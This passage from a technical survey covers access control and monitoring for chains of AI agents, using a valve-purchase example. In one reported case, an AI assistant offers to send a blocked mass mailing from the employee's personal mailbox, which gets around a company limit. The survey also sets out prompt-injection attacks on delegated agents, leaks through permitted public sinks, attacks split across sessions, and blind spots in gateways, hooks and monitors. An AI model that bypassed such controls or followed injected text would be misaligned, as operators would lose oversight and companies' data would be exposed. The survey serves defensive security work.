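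In the valve purchase, the supplier's policy might admit the broker's sourcing agent and allow it ten one-time keys. If each key yields a token that covers 50 requests, the agent can make at most 500 requests unless the supplier extends the allowance.

Syros and colleagues tested SAGA against eight kinds of hostile agent. It rejected seven, including agents that reused another agent's token or tried to register copies of themselves. The eighth had a valid token and got through, but only until the token ran out. SAGA added 0.165 seconds in tests on scheduling, expense reports and writing, with the agents and the Provider on different continents. That was less than 0.6% of the time the fastest task took.

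SAGA controls who may contact whom, but not what they may ask for. An attacker who takes over the broker's agent can contact everyone that agent could. All parties must also trust the same Provider, since nobody has yet designed a way for several Providers to work together.

*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) describes how a compromised Provider could admit users without checking who they are, give keys to agents that a policy excludes, or silently discard an owner's request to shut an agent down. Requiring several machines to agree on each decision would prevent this, but it cut the number of common requests the system could handle to about 1% of the original. Monitoring the Provider's logs kept about 95% of that capacity, and sending the Provider test requests kept about 85%, but these methods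 detect most attacks rather than prevent them.

### Exchanging a credential for a narrower one

Once the called service can identify the agent, the agent needs a credential that covers only its part of the task. One method is token exchange, defined in the internet standard RFC 8693. The purchasing agent presents its token to a token service and requests another for the broker's agent. The new token can name the manufacturer and the agent acting for it, and can list earlier agents in the chain. Muruaga points out that recording the chain does not reduce the authority passed along it. A token service may issue a narrower token, but the standard does not require it to.

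Macaroons, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, make narrowing part of the credential itself. The issuer has a secret key k and a keyed hash function H, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The issuer and later holders add conditions one at a time:

s₀ = H(k, identifier)

s₁ = H(s₀, "quotes only")

s₂ = H(s₁, "expires at 15:00")

The recipient of the macaroon gets the list of conditions and only the last value, s₂. They can add a condition by computing s₃, but to remove "expires at 15:00" they would need s₁, which they cannot work out from s₂. The service that checks the macaroon has k, so it can recompute the sequence and confirm that every condition holds. The broker's agent could narrow its macaroon for the supplier without contacting the manufacturer.

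However, checking a macaroon requires k, and anyone who has k can also create new macaroons. The manufacturer would probably not want to share k with three other companies. Biscuit, a later design, uses public-key signatures instead, so any company can check a token with the issuer's public key but cannot forge one.

### Binding, expiry and revocation

If a narrow token is a bearer token, a thief can still use it for whatever it covers. Two standards tie a token to its holder. With mutual TLS, the agent and the service both present certificates when they open an encrypted connection, and the token works only with the certificate identified in it. With DPoP, the agent signs a short proof for each request with a private key, and the service checks the proof against the key identified in the token. Someone who copies only the token cannot produce the proof. Neither method helps if the attacker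 controls the agent and can use its private key.

A short token lifetime limits the damage in that case, if the attacker cannot keep renewing the token. The Drift attacker had reached the cloud account where the tokens were stored. If the attacker could also have used that account to request new tokens, hourly expiry might have made little difference.

A token must also expire no later than the one it came from. Suppose instead that every token lasts ten minutes and each agent can issue a new one just before its own expires. The broker's token could then last until about minute 20 and the supplier's until about minute 30, even though the manufacturer's authority ended at minute 10.

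Revocation means withdrawing a permission or credential before it expires. It must also cover every credential derived from the withdrawn one, or the supplier's agent could keep working after the manufacturer had cancelled the purchase. This is hard with tokens that a service can validate on its own, because the service does not check with the issuer whether they have been revoked. Checking with the issuer every time adds a delay and fails if the issuer is offline, but without that check a revoked token will work until it expires.

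Dantuluri and Sundi compared nine existing standards with their requirements, based on their own reading of the specifications. Here are their ratings for the methods above:

| Method | Narrows at each hop | Tied to its holder | Short-lived | Revocation reaches all checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Macaroons | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
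| Biscuit | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Mutual TLS and DPoP | No | Yes | No | No |
| SPIFFE | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |

None of the nine fully provides revocation. The individual methods are mature, but Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard way to combine them when one agent delegates to another. Their own broker does combine them, and it cut a compromised agent's reach to an average of 1.5 actions.

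### What MCP and the official standards provide

The July 2026 MCP rules, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), tie each token to one named server. According to *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*, this has been mandatory since mid-2025. The rules also forbid servers from passing on the tokens they receive, so a tool server that calls a second service needs a separate token for that service.

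The rules leave gaps. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and servers on the user's computer read their credentials from its environment instead. The tokens are bearer tokens, so a stolen one works on its named server until it expires.

The rules may encourage permission creep. A client that needs another permission is supposed to request a new token that combines it with all the permissions it requested before, so that it doesn't lose access it needs for other operations. But an agent that starts by reading files and later has to change one will then hold both permissions, even if it never needs to change a file again.

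Official work on agent identity is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk in November, reported that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses but still described the project as "planned". In October, NIST also published a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

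More general guidance is further along. In September, NIST (2026) released final guidelines on protecting access tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that they cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. The guidelines could help an operator protect each company's tokens, but the valve purchase also needs a common format for authority that passes between companies. *Architecture for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance* (2026), an April draft at the IETF, the internet's main standards body, describes how to link an agent's authority to a responsible person but leaves the protocol and message format to others.

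### How DelegateGuard works

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, published in October, bring narrowing and revocation together in one reference monitor. Trusted software first turns the user's task into a grant:

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

Here h is the holder, p the purpose, L the labels of the data the holder may handle, and O the permitted operations. S is the set of permitted sinks, which are places data can be sent, such as an email address, a database field or another agent. d is the maximum number of further handovers, and r records whether someone has revoked the grant. The agent receives an identifier that it cannot forge and that refers to the grant in the monitor's records.

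When an agent proposes an action under a grant, the monitor allows it only if all of these conditions hold:

- The agent is the grant's holder.
- The action's purpose falls within the granted purpose.
- The operation is in O.
- Every label on the data is in L.
- The sink is in S.
- Neither this grant nor any grant it came from has been revoked.

When an agent delegates, the attenuation rule requires the new grant's purpose to fall within the old grant's purpose. The new grant's labels, operations and sinks must be subsets of the old grant's, and its d must be smaller. An agent with d = 0 cannot delegate.

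Revoking a grant also revokes every grant derived from it. This matters when work waits in a queue, because an agent may start its part after the user has cancelled the task. The prototype has no expiry times, but Tran-Truong and colleagues note that an operator could add them as another limit that can only shrink.

### What the DelegateGuard tests found

The researchers built five office workflows: sorting email, scheduling a meeting, summarising a contract, reviewing code and following up with a customer. An attacker's text could arrive through a tool's output, shared memory or a message from another agent. The attacker's goal was to send data outside, gain more authority or act after revocation. This gives 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 attacked cases, each paired with a case in which the agent only did its job.

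DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 legitimate actions. This mainly confirms that it enforces its own rules, because every attack broke one of them. The researchers also gave the cases to two small open models, which proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 cases. DelegateGuard blocked every one.

In a more realistic experiment, agents running on Qwen2.5-7B, one of the small models, could exchange messages and try again after a refusal. The experiment used the same five workflows and three routes for the attacker's text, but with three arrangements of agents instead of three kinds of attack. Data leaked in 38 of the 45 attacked runs (84%) without the monitor and in nine (20%) with it. In the 45 runs without an attack, the agents completed every run and the monitor blocked no legitimate action. A stronger model would probably have leaked less without the monitor.

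All nine leaks came from the code review workflow, the only one in which the agent had to write to a public place. That workflow was attacked nine times, by three routes in each of three arrangements, and leaked every time. The figure of 0.20 therefore reflects the choice of workflows, one in five of which required writing to a public place, and does not predict how much data would leak elsewhere.

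In a separate test with scripted agents, a plain list of permitted sinks also brought the leak rate down to 0.20. In ten other cases, DelegateGuard blocked actions that the plain list allowed. In five of these, an agent tried to continue after its task had been cancelled, and in the other five, it tried to send the wrong data to a permitted sink.

### Applying the rule to the valve purchase

The manufacturer could write one grant for its purchasing agent, but this would be dangerous. DelegateGuard checks labels and sinks separately, so a grant that included both contract prices and the broker would allow the agent to send the prices to the broker. Two separate grants avoid this:

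| Grant | Data labels | Operations | Sinks | Further handovers (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent, to compare offers and order | Contract prices, order details, offers | Read, order | Ordering system | 0 |
| Purchasing agent, to obtain offers | Order details, delivery details, offers | Send, delegate | Manufacturer, broker, listed suppliers and freight firms | 2 |
| Broker's sourcing agent | Order details, delivery details, offers | Send, delegate | Manufacturer, broker, two of the suppliers, one freight firm | 1 |
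| Supplier's quoting agent | Order details, offers | Send | Broker | 0 |
| Freight agent | Delivery details, offers | Send | Broker | 0 |

Suppose the supplier's quote contains a note asking for the current contract price. The purchasing agent may be fooled, but none of its grants covers both contract prices and writing to the broker. If the freight agent tries to place an order, the monitor blocks it because that agent's grant includes only sending. If the manufacturer cancels the purchase, revoking the second grant also ends the last three.

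The manufacturer has to list possible suppliers beforehand, because every sink further down the chain must already appear in its grant and the broker chooses the supplier only after the task has begun. DelegateGuard also assumes that all actions pass through its monitor, but the agents in this chain run on four companies' systems.

### Narrowing with a memory of earlier actions

Muruaga's design, published in August 2026, also narrows authority at each hop. A scope consists of permitted resources R, action types A and data classes D, together with forbidden combinations of actions X. When one agent delegates to another, the monitor combines the caller's scope with the one for the new agent's role:

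S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The new agent gets only what both scopes permit, and every ban in either scope applies to it.

Muruaga's monitor differs from DelegateGuard mainly in its forbidden combinations. It tracks earlier actions, so it can block an agent from sending an external message after the agent has read a contract. DelegateGuard would allow the message if its labels and sink were permitted. Muruaga's monitor also checks each action against the agent's identity, the current task and its declared purpose. High-impact actions need a single-use approval tied to their exact values, and the monitor blocks any action it cannot record.

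Muruaga tested the design by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, as if the model had already been hijacked. On AgentDojo, a public set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, attacks that tried to steal data succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the monitor and never with it. The monitor also cut the success rate from 38.6% to 4.0% for attacks that deleted things, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that changed things, such as calendar entries.

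The protection against data theft depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations of actions. On another public test, InjecAgent, the monitor blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. After Muruaga removed one pair of actions from the list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded.

The extra checks also stopped useful work. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate on the AgentDojo test cases fell by 13.9 percentage points when the monitor refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve such actions. DelegateGuard's tests showed no loss, but they used five workflows that its designers had built, each with one legitimate sink. Muruaga's figures are probably a better guide to how much useful work the checks would stop in practice.

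The memory lasts only one session. If a hijacked purchasing agent read a contract on Monday and wrote to the broker in a new session on Tuesday, the monitor would not connect the two actions. Muruaga confirmed that attacks split this way get through.

### Signed purchase mandates

DelegateGuard's grant has no field for an amount of money, and the supplier cannot easily check records on the manufacturer's monitor. A signed purchase mandate solves both problems, but only for the authority to buy.

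Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what a buyer has authorised. With an intent mandate, the buyer signs conditions under which an agent may buy something later, such as the product, the highest price and an expiry date. With a cart mandate, the buyer signs the exact items and total price of one purchase.

The manufacturer's buyer could sign an intent mandate for 400 valves of one model, costing at most €50,000 in total, for delivery to one address within a month. The supplier could check the signature itself instead of trusting the broker's claim that the manufacturer wanted the valves. If the broker's agent changed the quantity to 4,000, the order would no longer match the mandate. A false message that the finance department had approved a higher price would not raise the limit, because it would lack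 the buyer's signature.

As with a macaroon, another company can check the limits without relying on the agent that presents them. But a valid signature does not show whether someone has already used the mandate. If the broker's agent gave it to two suppliers, and each checked only the signature, the manufacturer could receive 800 valves and bills for up to €100,000. To prevent this, the suppliers would have to check a shared record of used mandates, perhaps kept by the payment company, before accepting an order.

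### What narrower authority cannot prevent

**Permitted sinks.** Suppose a monitor checks the holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and chain of grants, but not the content or amount of data. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that if such a monitor permits a sink that outsiders can observe, an agent can leak secrets through it (Proposition 1). This limit explains the leaks in code review.

The proof compares a harmless message with one that contains a secret. The two differ only in content and have the same holder, purpose, labels, operation and sink. The monitor receives the same information about both, so it has to make the same decision. Since it allows the harmless message, it also allows the one containing the secret, and anyone who can observe the sink can read the secret.

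The proposition's claim that "arbitrary" secrets can leak is true only if an agent can mislabel its data. In the design, labels come from the systems that hold the data, but the prototype accepts the labels that the agent declares. With reliable labels, only data whose labels the grant permits could leak, though that could still be a lot. If "order details" covered five years of orders, the broker's agent could send the supplier all of them when it needed to send only one.

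The researchers then tried three more workflows with public sinks, and 36 of 84 attacks leaked data. When they treated every legitimate sink as internal, no attacks leaked data. For public sinks, they recommend also checking the content of each message.

Attenuation preserves any mistake in the chain's first grant. When the researchers added one outside sink to that grant "for convenience", 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. The monitor worked exactly as before, but it stopped only the attacks that used revoked grants.

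Some grants that were too narrow stopped all useful work. When the grant omitted permission to send data, for example, the monitor blocked all 45 legitimate cases. Operators would notice that immediately, whereas a grant that is too broad may cause no trouble until someone attacks. They may therefore widen grants more readily than they narrow them. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend refusing outside sinks by default and adding a new one only when a person or a company rule confirms it.

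Nobody can write a minimal grant in advance for a task whose steps are unknown. If both listed suppliers have run out of valves, the broker's agent may find a third, but it cannot add that supplier to its own grant. The manufacturer could authorise any supplier the broker approves, but then the broker would in effect decide where the order details may go.

An agent can instead ask for more authority when it needs it. Muruaga describes Progent, a system that automatically applies changes that narrow an agent's permissions but requires explicit approval for changes that widen them, so the model does not make that decision. Frequent requests would again lead people to approve them out of habit, and each one can delay a purchase that the agent was supposed to handle alone.

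An agent with very little authority can still do its job badly or dishonestly. The broker's agent could recommend the supplier that pays the broker the highest commission, or leave out the condition that a price applies only to brass valves. It could do either with only the permissions in its grant.

This gap can be large. In Muruaga's tests on InjecAgent, 60.4% of the attacks that aimed to cause direct harm still worked, because each needed only one action that the agent was allowed to take. Muruaga's design relies on other software to check the values in such an action, such as whether a payment is going to the right account. The manufacturer could compare the account number with its own records, but it has no record of why the broker's agent preferred one supplier to another.

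## Where a monitor can stand and what it sees from there

An agent can act dishonestly within the authority it has been granted, so operators also need to watch how it uses that authority. They use monitors, which record agents' actions and can sometimes block them. A monitor can evaluate only the activity that reaches it. An operator can place one inside the agent program, at a gateway, at the identity provider, on the machine or network, or at the service that receives the call.

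### Inside the agent program

A monitor inside the agent's own software gets the most detail. Many agent frameworks let developers attach a hook, which is code that runs just before or after a step such as a tool call. A hook that runs before a tool call has access to the tool's name, the inputs the model chose and everything the model has read so far. It can pass this information to a policy check and cancel the call if the check refuses it.

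Microsoft's Agent Control Specification defines eight points for such checks: the agent's start and shutdown, the user's input, the final output, and the moments before and after each model call and each tool call. In Microsoft's example, an email agent must not write to outsiders. Before the agent sends a message, the check tests the recipient against this rule and returns a refusal if the recipient is an outsider. The software running the agent must then enforce the refusal.

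The specification doesn't carry information from one check to the next. Suppose the manufacturer forbids its purchasing agent to write to the broker after reading a contract. When the agent's software submits a message to the broker for checking, it has to include the fact that the agent has read a contract, or the check will allow the message.

The delay depends on the kind of check. Comparing a call with a fixed rule takes microseconds, as with the authorisation broker described earlier. If a second language model judges the call, the agent may wait several seconds.

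A hook can catch only the actions that the platform reports to it. The security company Gen found that it could block an action on one agent platform but not even detect it on another. An attacker who takes over the agent's program, not just its model, may be able to disable the hooks.

### At a gateway

A gateway is a server that carries calls between an operator's agents and the tools, services and outside agents they use. MCP defines how an agent finds and calls a tool, but Microsoft points out that it has no layer that decides whether a particular call may run. A gateway can add that layer, and agentgateway (2026) describes using its software to do this for calls to tools, other agents and ordinary web services.

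The gateway can record each call's sender, destination, inputs and response. It can also refuse the call or remove data from it, and it applies the same rules to agents built with different frameworks. But it does not record what the model retrieved from local memory or why the model made the call, unless the agent sends that information too. An agent with a direct internet connection can bypass the gateway, so the operator has to block routes that don't pass through it.

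Each call makes an extra network trip, which usually adds a few milliseconds within one data centre, and inspection adds more time. The Hacker News' *Radio With No Radar* (2026) puts runtime decisions in the range of milliseconds. That is plausible for fixed rules, but not for a check that waits for a large language model.

A gateway also gives attackers a single place to reach many agents' traffic. According to the article, attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that connects agents to language models, in March 2026. The malicious versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but the security company CloudSEK later estimated that more than 2,500 organisations had been exposed.

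### At the identity provider

An identity provider checks who an agent is and issues its tokens. Okta's *What CISOs need to know about AI agent runtime security* describes a log of every authorisation, with the agent's ID, the user context and the outcome. The provider can refuse to issue a token or stop renewing it.

After an agent receives a token from the identity provider, it usually calls the service directly. The provider's log might show that a purchasing agent received a token for the contract system at 10:00, but not whether it read one contract or 300. The provider also has no record of calls made with a fixed key that an employee copied into a settings file.

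The delay is small because it occurs once per token. An agent that works for an hour with ten-minute tokens needs six, no matter how many calls it makes.

### On the machine or network

A monitor on the agent's machine can record which programs the agent starts, which files they open and which connections they make. It can block these actions even if the agent framework reports nothing. This matters because many tools can run commands on the machine. *The Data Behind the Agent Governance Gap* (2026), from the security vendor Reco, reports that half of 500 published agent tools can do so. However, the monitor has little information about the purpose of a command, so copying a file may look the same in a backup and a theft.

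A network firewall can check outgoing connections. Aviatrix's *Contain Enterprise AI Agents* describes one that blocks any connection to a destination not on a permitted list. The firewall runs outside the agent, so an attacker who takes over the agent has no monitoring process inside the agent to disable. Checking an address adds little delay.

Most network traffic is encrypted. Unless the firewall decrypts it, which takes longer, it records only the address, time and volume. In that record, a message that gives the broker a confidential contract price would look much like any other message sent to the broker. Aviatrix, which sells the firewall, acknowledges that an agent can exchange data with an MCP server on the same machine without producing network traffic. The firewall cannot detect those calls.

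### At the service that receives the call

The receiving service makes the last check before an action takes effect. The manufacturer's ordering system can record who placed an order and apply its spending limit even if the order bypassed the gateway or came from a thief with a stolen token. The check is part of processing the order, so it adds hardly any delay. But the ordering system does not receive the buyer's original request or the documents the model read, so an order for the wrong valves would look normal.

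A monitor in this position can also compare activity across customers. In the Drift thefts, Salesforce ran the service behind all the affected accounts, so it was better placed than any single customer to notice the pattern. The manufacturer can put a monitor in this position for its own ordering system but not for the supplier's.

### What the manufacturer can see

Suppose the manufacturer has monitors in all five positions. The table shows what they can record about the three hops in the valve purchase and, for comparison, about a call to the manufacturer's own ordering system. Each "No" is followed by the name of the company whose monitor could record the call.

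| Call | Inside the agent | Gateway | Identity provider | Machine or network | Receiving service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent to its own ordering system | Yes: order and earlier steps | Yes: order and answer | Partly: token issued | Partly: connection | Yes: order and result |
| Hop 1: purchasing agent to broker | Yes: message and reply | Yes: message and reply | Partly: token, if the manufacturer issued it | Partly: address, time and volume | No: broker |
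| Hop 2: broker to supplier | No: broker | No: broker | No: broker | No: broker | No: supplier |
| Hop 3: broker to freight company | No: broker | No: broker | No: broker | No: broker | No: freight company |

The manufacturer cannot see the broker's call to the supplier from any position. It may know that the broker took 40 seconds to reply and that the offer names a supplier. It cannot tell whether the broker's agent asked one supplier or five, or what the agent told them about the manufacturer. Another monitor would not help, because the call starts and ends on other companies' systems. The broker could record all three hops, but it is also the company whose choices the manufacturer would most like to check.

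### Carrying one identifier across companies

The companies could make their separate records easier to connect by labelling them with the same identifier. W3C Trace Context, a web standard, provides a way to do this. Each request includes a trace ID, which stays the same for the whole task, and the ID of the caller's span, which is the record of one operation. In the valve purchase:

1. The purchasing agent's software creates trace ID T, records its request as span A, and sends T and A to the broker.
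2. The broker's software records its work as span B, with A as the parent, and sends T and B to the supplier.
3. The supplier's software records its work as span C, with B as the parent.

Anyone who has all three records can search for T and follow the parent IDs to reconstruct the path from A to C.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, includes conventions for naming the steps an agent takes. According to the industry foundation AAIF, one span covers the whole agent run, and spans for model calls and tool calls are nested under it. In mid-2026, AAIF described the conventions as still experimental. The conventions also cover passing trace IDs through MCP, but the software company TrueFoundry warns that not every MCP implementation follows them.

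Kubernetes' *0033 Observability*, a design document for agent networks, recommends a second standard, W3C Baggage, to carry the IDs of the agent and the user who delegated authority, for use in runtime decisions. But neither standard adds a signature, so any company in the chain could change the IDs. The supplier would still need separate proof of who is calling.

The link breaks if the broker strips T and starts a new trace. The supplier's records then have an ID that the manufacturer never received, although the broker may keep a list that matches new IDs to old ones. If the broker's software ignores T, the broker may have no such list, and someone would have to match the records by time and content.

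The broker might also pass T on but refuse to share its logs. The manufacturer would then see no more of the chain than before, but it could ask the supplier about T, which is easier for the supplier to look up than a request for valves made some time on Tuesday.

Companies may have good reasons not to pass an ID on. *The Observer Pattern*, by the developer ravikiran438, warns that identifiers crossing company boundaries need careful privacy review. For example, a supplier that received T through two competing brokers could work out that both were quoting for the same buyer. Every agent also has to follow the same conventions, and each new agent may need its own integration work, which is awkward when the broker's agent chooses a supplier mid-task.

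### OWASP's Agent Control Standard

The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is meant to give monitors the same hooks on every agent platform. It is separate from Microsoft's specification, which has the same initials. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) dates the standard's first public version to 27 May 2026. In September the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that it had received the standard as a donation.

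OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is a short page. It describes a standard for how platforms expose hooks and how policies work through them, so that an operator can use the same controls with different frameworks. The individual control points appear in OWASP's *Supported hooks*, which uses the standard's earlier name, Agent Observability Standard. A separate program called a guardian agent can allow, deny or modify:

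- the user message or other event that starts the agent
- a tool call and its result
- what the agent retrieves from memory or a knowledge source, and what it stores in memory
- the agent's final response
- messages to and from MCP servers

The list also includes A2A events, such as delegating a task to another agent, cancelling the task or checking its status. ACS therefore covers calls between companies, but only from the caller's side.

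In OWASP's *Extending A2A*, the calling agent first submits its outgoing message to its guardian. If the guardian allows the message, the agent sends it, then submits the reply to the guardian before using it. In one example, an agent asks another for a medical diagnosis. The guardian masks the patient's name, date of birth, and patient and insurance numbers but leaves the symptoms and test results.

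The manufacturer's guardian could remove a contract price from a message to the broker in the same way. But the procedure gives the guardian no report of what the broker does before it replies. If the broker had its own guardian, that guardian could check the call to the supplier, but the procedure doesn't pass that guardian's findings to the manufacturer. The calling agent's software also has to carry out the guardian's decisions, and could ignore them if it were compromised.

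Agent Control Standard's draft of version 0.1.0 does not require platforms to support A2A. It defines 16 hooks, and a platform must provide at least the six that cover the start and end of a session, the incoming message or event, each tool call and its result, and the agent's response. Platforms must also check MCP messages and keep a tamper-evident record of each session. An optional inventory lists the outside agents that an agent uses. The manufacturer's inventory would include the broker's agent, but not the suppliers it calls.

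The roadmap in the Agent Control Standard README puts A2A support for calling agents in version 1. It puts changes to A2A itself, to support denying and modifying messages, in version 3.

### Agents inside purchased software

Some agents run inside software that an organization has bought, such as Copilot in Microsoft 365 or Claude in Salesforce, and use the product's own features as their tools. An agent in Salesforce can read customer records and comment on support cases without sending anything through the organization's gateway.

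*Radio With No Radar* describes a case in which a control in one product did not cover an agent connected to several. An employee asked an AI assistant to start a mass mailing, which failed because it exceeded a limit on recipients. The assistant was also connected to the employee's personal mailbox and offered to send the messages from there. The employee approved without realising that this bypassed the company's system. The solution was a rule blocking any attempt to reach more than 50 outside domains.

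The article, which appears to be marketing for Reco, argues that the agents a company hosts itself are the smallest and slowest-growing group. *The Third-Party Agent Problem* (The Hacker News, 2026), which also appears to be marketing for Reco, reports that about 1,280 outside products in the environments Reco studied contain AI. About 282 of them (22%) use single sign-on, which lets employees log in through their company's identity provider.

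These are vendor figures, and they count products rather than agents. At least one kind of monitor can detect the other 998, since Reco counted them. Single sign-on does not make the 282 fully visible, because the identity provider may record an employee's login to a product without recording anything its agent does afterwards.

Reco also reports that four in five AI tools run without IT oversight. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight*, the report draws partly on data from large companies that use Reco's platform. SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight* notes that the tools include browser extensions and MCP servers, so the figure is not a share of agents either.

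For agents inside purchased software, customers depend mostly on the vendor's hooks and logs. They can sometimes also check the service where an action takes effect. For example, Slack Code lets users ask a coding agent in a chat to write code and propose the change on GitHub. The request may never pass through the customer's gateway, but the customer can still review the proposed change on GitHub.

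The broker may have the same problem. If its sourcing agent runs inside purchased sales software, the call to the supplier may bypass the broker's gateway, and the broker would need the software vendor's logs to find out what its own agent asked.

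## How monitors judge a chain, and what they miss

A monitor in the right place still has to tell harmful activity from ordinary work. It can compare events with fixed rules, track where data came from and where it is going, look for agents that behave differently from the others, or have a language model read the session. Its detection rate is the share of harmful chains it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless chains it flags.

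### Fixed rules over sequences

An agent may have good reason to read a settings file that contains passwords, or to contact an outside server, but contacting the server soon after reading the file could be theft. In October 2026 the network company Cisco released Project Quarry, an open-source language for writing rules about such sequences. Townsend (2026), in *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks*, says it targets attacks that emerge only across a series of harmless-looking actions.

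Quarry processes a session's history in order, including messages, tool calls, their results and MCP traffic. Goodtech's *Cisco publie Quarry en open source pour surveiller les agents d'IA* gives the example of a rule that raises an alarm if an agent contacts an outside server within four steps of reading secrets. Quarry turns each rule into a finite automaton, a simple program that is always in one of a fixed number of states. Reading secrets would put this rule's automaton into a waiting state for four steps, and an outside request in that time would trigger the alarm. Rules can also use trained models, for example to detect instructions hidden in an image.

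When a rule matches, Quarry returns the actions and text that triggered it so that a person can check them. Other software then decides whether to warn, block or quarantine, as Antipov (2026) explains in *ИИ-агент выполнял разрешённые команды, а в итоге проник в чужую инфраструктуру*. Antipov's main example is the July break-in at Hugging Face, where investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions that OpenAI's agents took over roughly two and a half days. Most of them looked like ordinary operations. Cisco already knew how the attack had unfolded when it used the published timeline to work out where Quarry might have raised an alarm, and it has not run Quarry on the real logs.

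Antipov gives no detection rate, false alarm rate or delay for Quarry. According to Agent Security Index's *Agent runtime security & posture*, Cisco says Quarry already runs in its commercial product AI Defense, but that doesn't show how well it performs.

A narrow rule can produce few false alarms. In *Evaluation Results*, from prodnull's much smaller project, one sequence rule raised five false alarms in 208,127 real coding-agent sessions (0.0024%), and a second raised none. These figures do not measure how many attacks the rules would catch. In a separate test on 144 tool results from an unfamiliar source, the project's tools for judging content caught every attack but also flagged 43% of the harmless results.

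Broader rules can easily flag agents wrongly as intruders. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* reports that ordinary coding agents set off rules the security company wrote to catch human attackers. The agents install software, automate browsers and try another approach when one fails, much as an intruder might.

A rule also works only if the log records the events it refers to. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through a monitor with rules about the order and timing of actions. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the monitor could do little more than flag risky types of action. A monitor cannot use such a log to check a rule like "no payment without an approval in the past hour".

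### Tracking where data came from

A second kind of monitor follows information through the system, however many steps it takes. SEAgent, which Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, works as follows:

1. Before deployment, someone labels each tool, agent and database. The labels record, for example, whether a source is trusted, whether it holds personal data and how much harm a tool could do.
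2. During a task, SEAgent builds a graph with a node for each user, agent, tool call and database. It adds an arrow wherever information passes from one to another.
3. Before each tool call, it compares the paths in the graph with its rules, then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. If no rule matches, it allows the call.

One rule blocks any path from an unchecked outside source to a tool that could change something important. Another stops highly sensitive personal data from reaching the email tool. A third limits an unverified agent to the least sensitive tools, even when it calls tools through other agents, which defends against confused deputies.

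Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, the public tests that Muruaga also used. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and never with SEAgent. On InjecAgent, success rates fell to zero from between 7% and 80%, depending on the type of attack. The InjecAgent results include an added set of attacks in which the attacker's text came from a document database.

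On a separate set of harmless tasks, SEAgent raised two false alarms. Both were on tasks that needed three or more tools, and they amounted to 5% of those tasks. An earlier defence, IsolateGPT, wrongly flagged 5% to 18% of the same harmless tasks. SEAgent's checks took 3 to 6 milliseconds on average, but the researchers measured this in simulations, without labelling the tools or enforcing the rules.

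The designers wrote the rules for the types of attack in the tests, and the email rule covers the route InjecAgent's attacks use to send out stolen data. The zeros therefore show that the rules work when someone has anticipated the attack and labelled everything correctly. For attacks between agents, the paper gives only a worked example, in which an unverified browser agent asks a smart-lock agent to open the front door.

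Both false alarms occurred when an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. The valve purchase has a more serious form of the same problem, because the task is meant to let an outside quote lead to an order. SEAgent would block every purchase if the manufacturer labelled the broker's agent as unverified, but would let a hostile quote through if the agent were labelled as trusted. The manufacturer could have SEAgent ask the buyer about each purchase, but then the buyer would have to spot the bad quote.

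Agents also have to keep labels when they summarise what they have read. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests of 49 combinations of memory system and model. When merging stored notes, 48 of them dropped limits on how far a source could be relied on. This led to unauthorised actions, which were prevented when each note kept its label. The cautious alternative is to give a summary the lowest trust level of anything in it, but then one untrusted quote makes the whole summary untrusted, which causes more false alarms.

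### Unusual patterns among agents

In 2025 Wang and colleagues introduced G-Safeguard, which looks for hostile agents in the pattern of messages within a group. It represents each agent as a node, with features drawn from what the agent has written, and each line of communication as an edge. A graph neural network, a model that classifies each node partly by its neighbours, estimates which agents are malicious. G-Safeguard then excludes the flagged agents from the conversation.

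G-Safeguard learns from examples labelled as malicious or harmless, so it depends on prior knowledge of what attacks look like. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a later system, BlindGuard, which learns without labelled attacks to deal with unknown threats. The paper's own system, XG-Guard, adds explanations of its decisions.

*SAIGuard* (June 2026), a successor, simulates the state of the agents' communication to act before harm occurs. It was tested on conversations that researchers generated and compared with six other detectors. Three of these are G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and XG-Guard, and the others are general methods for finding unusual nodes in a network. One compresses the graph and tries to rebuild it, on the theory that unusual nodes will be rebuilt least accurately. The other two compare each node with its neighbours.

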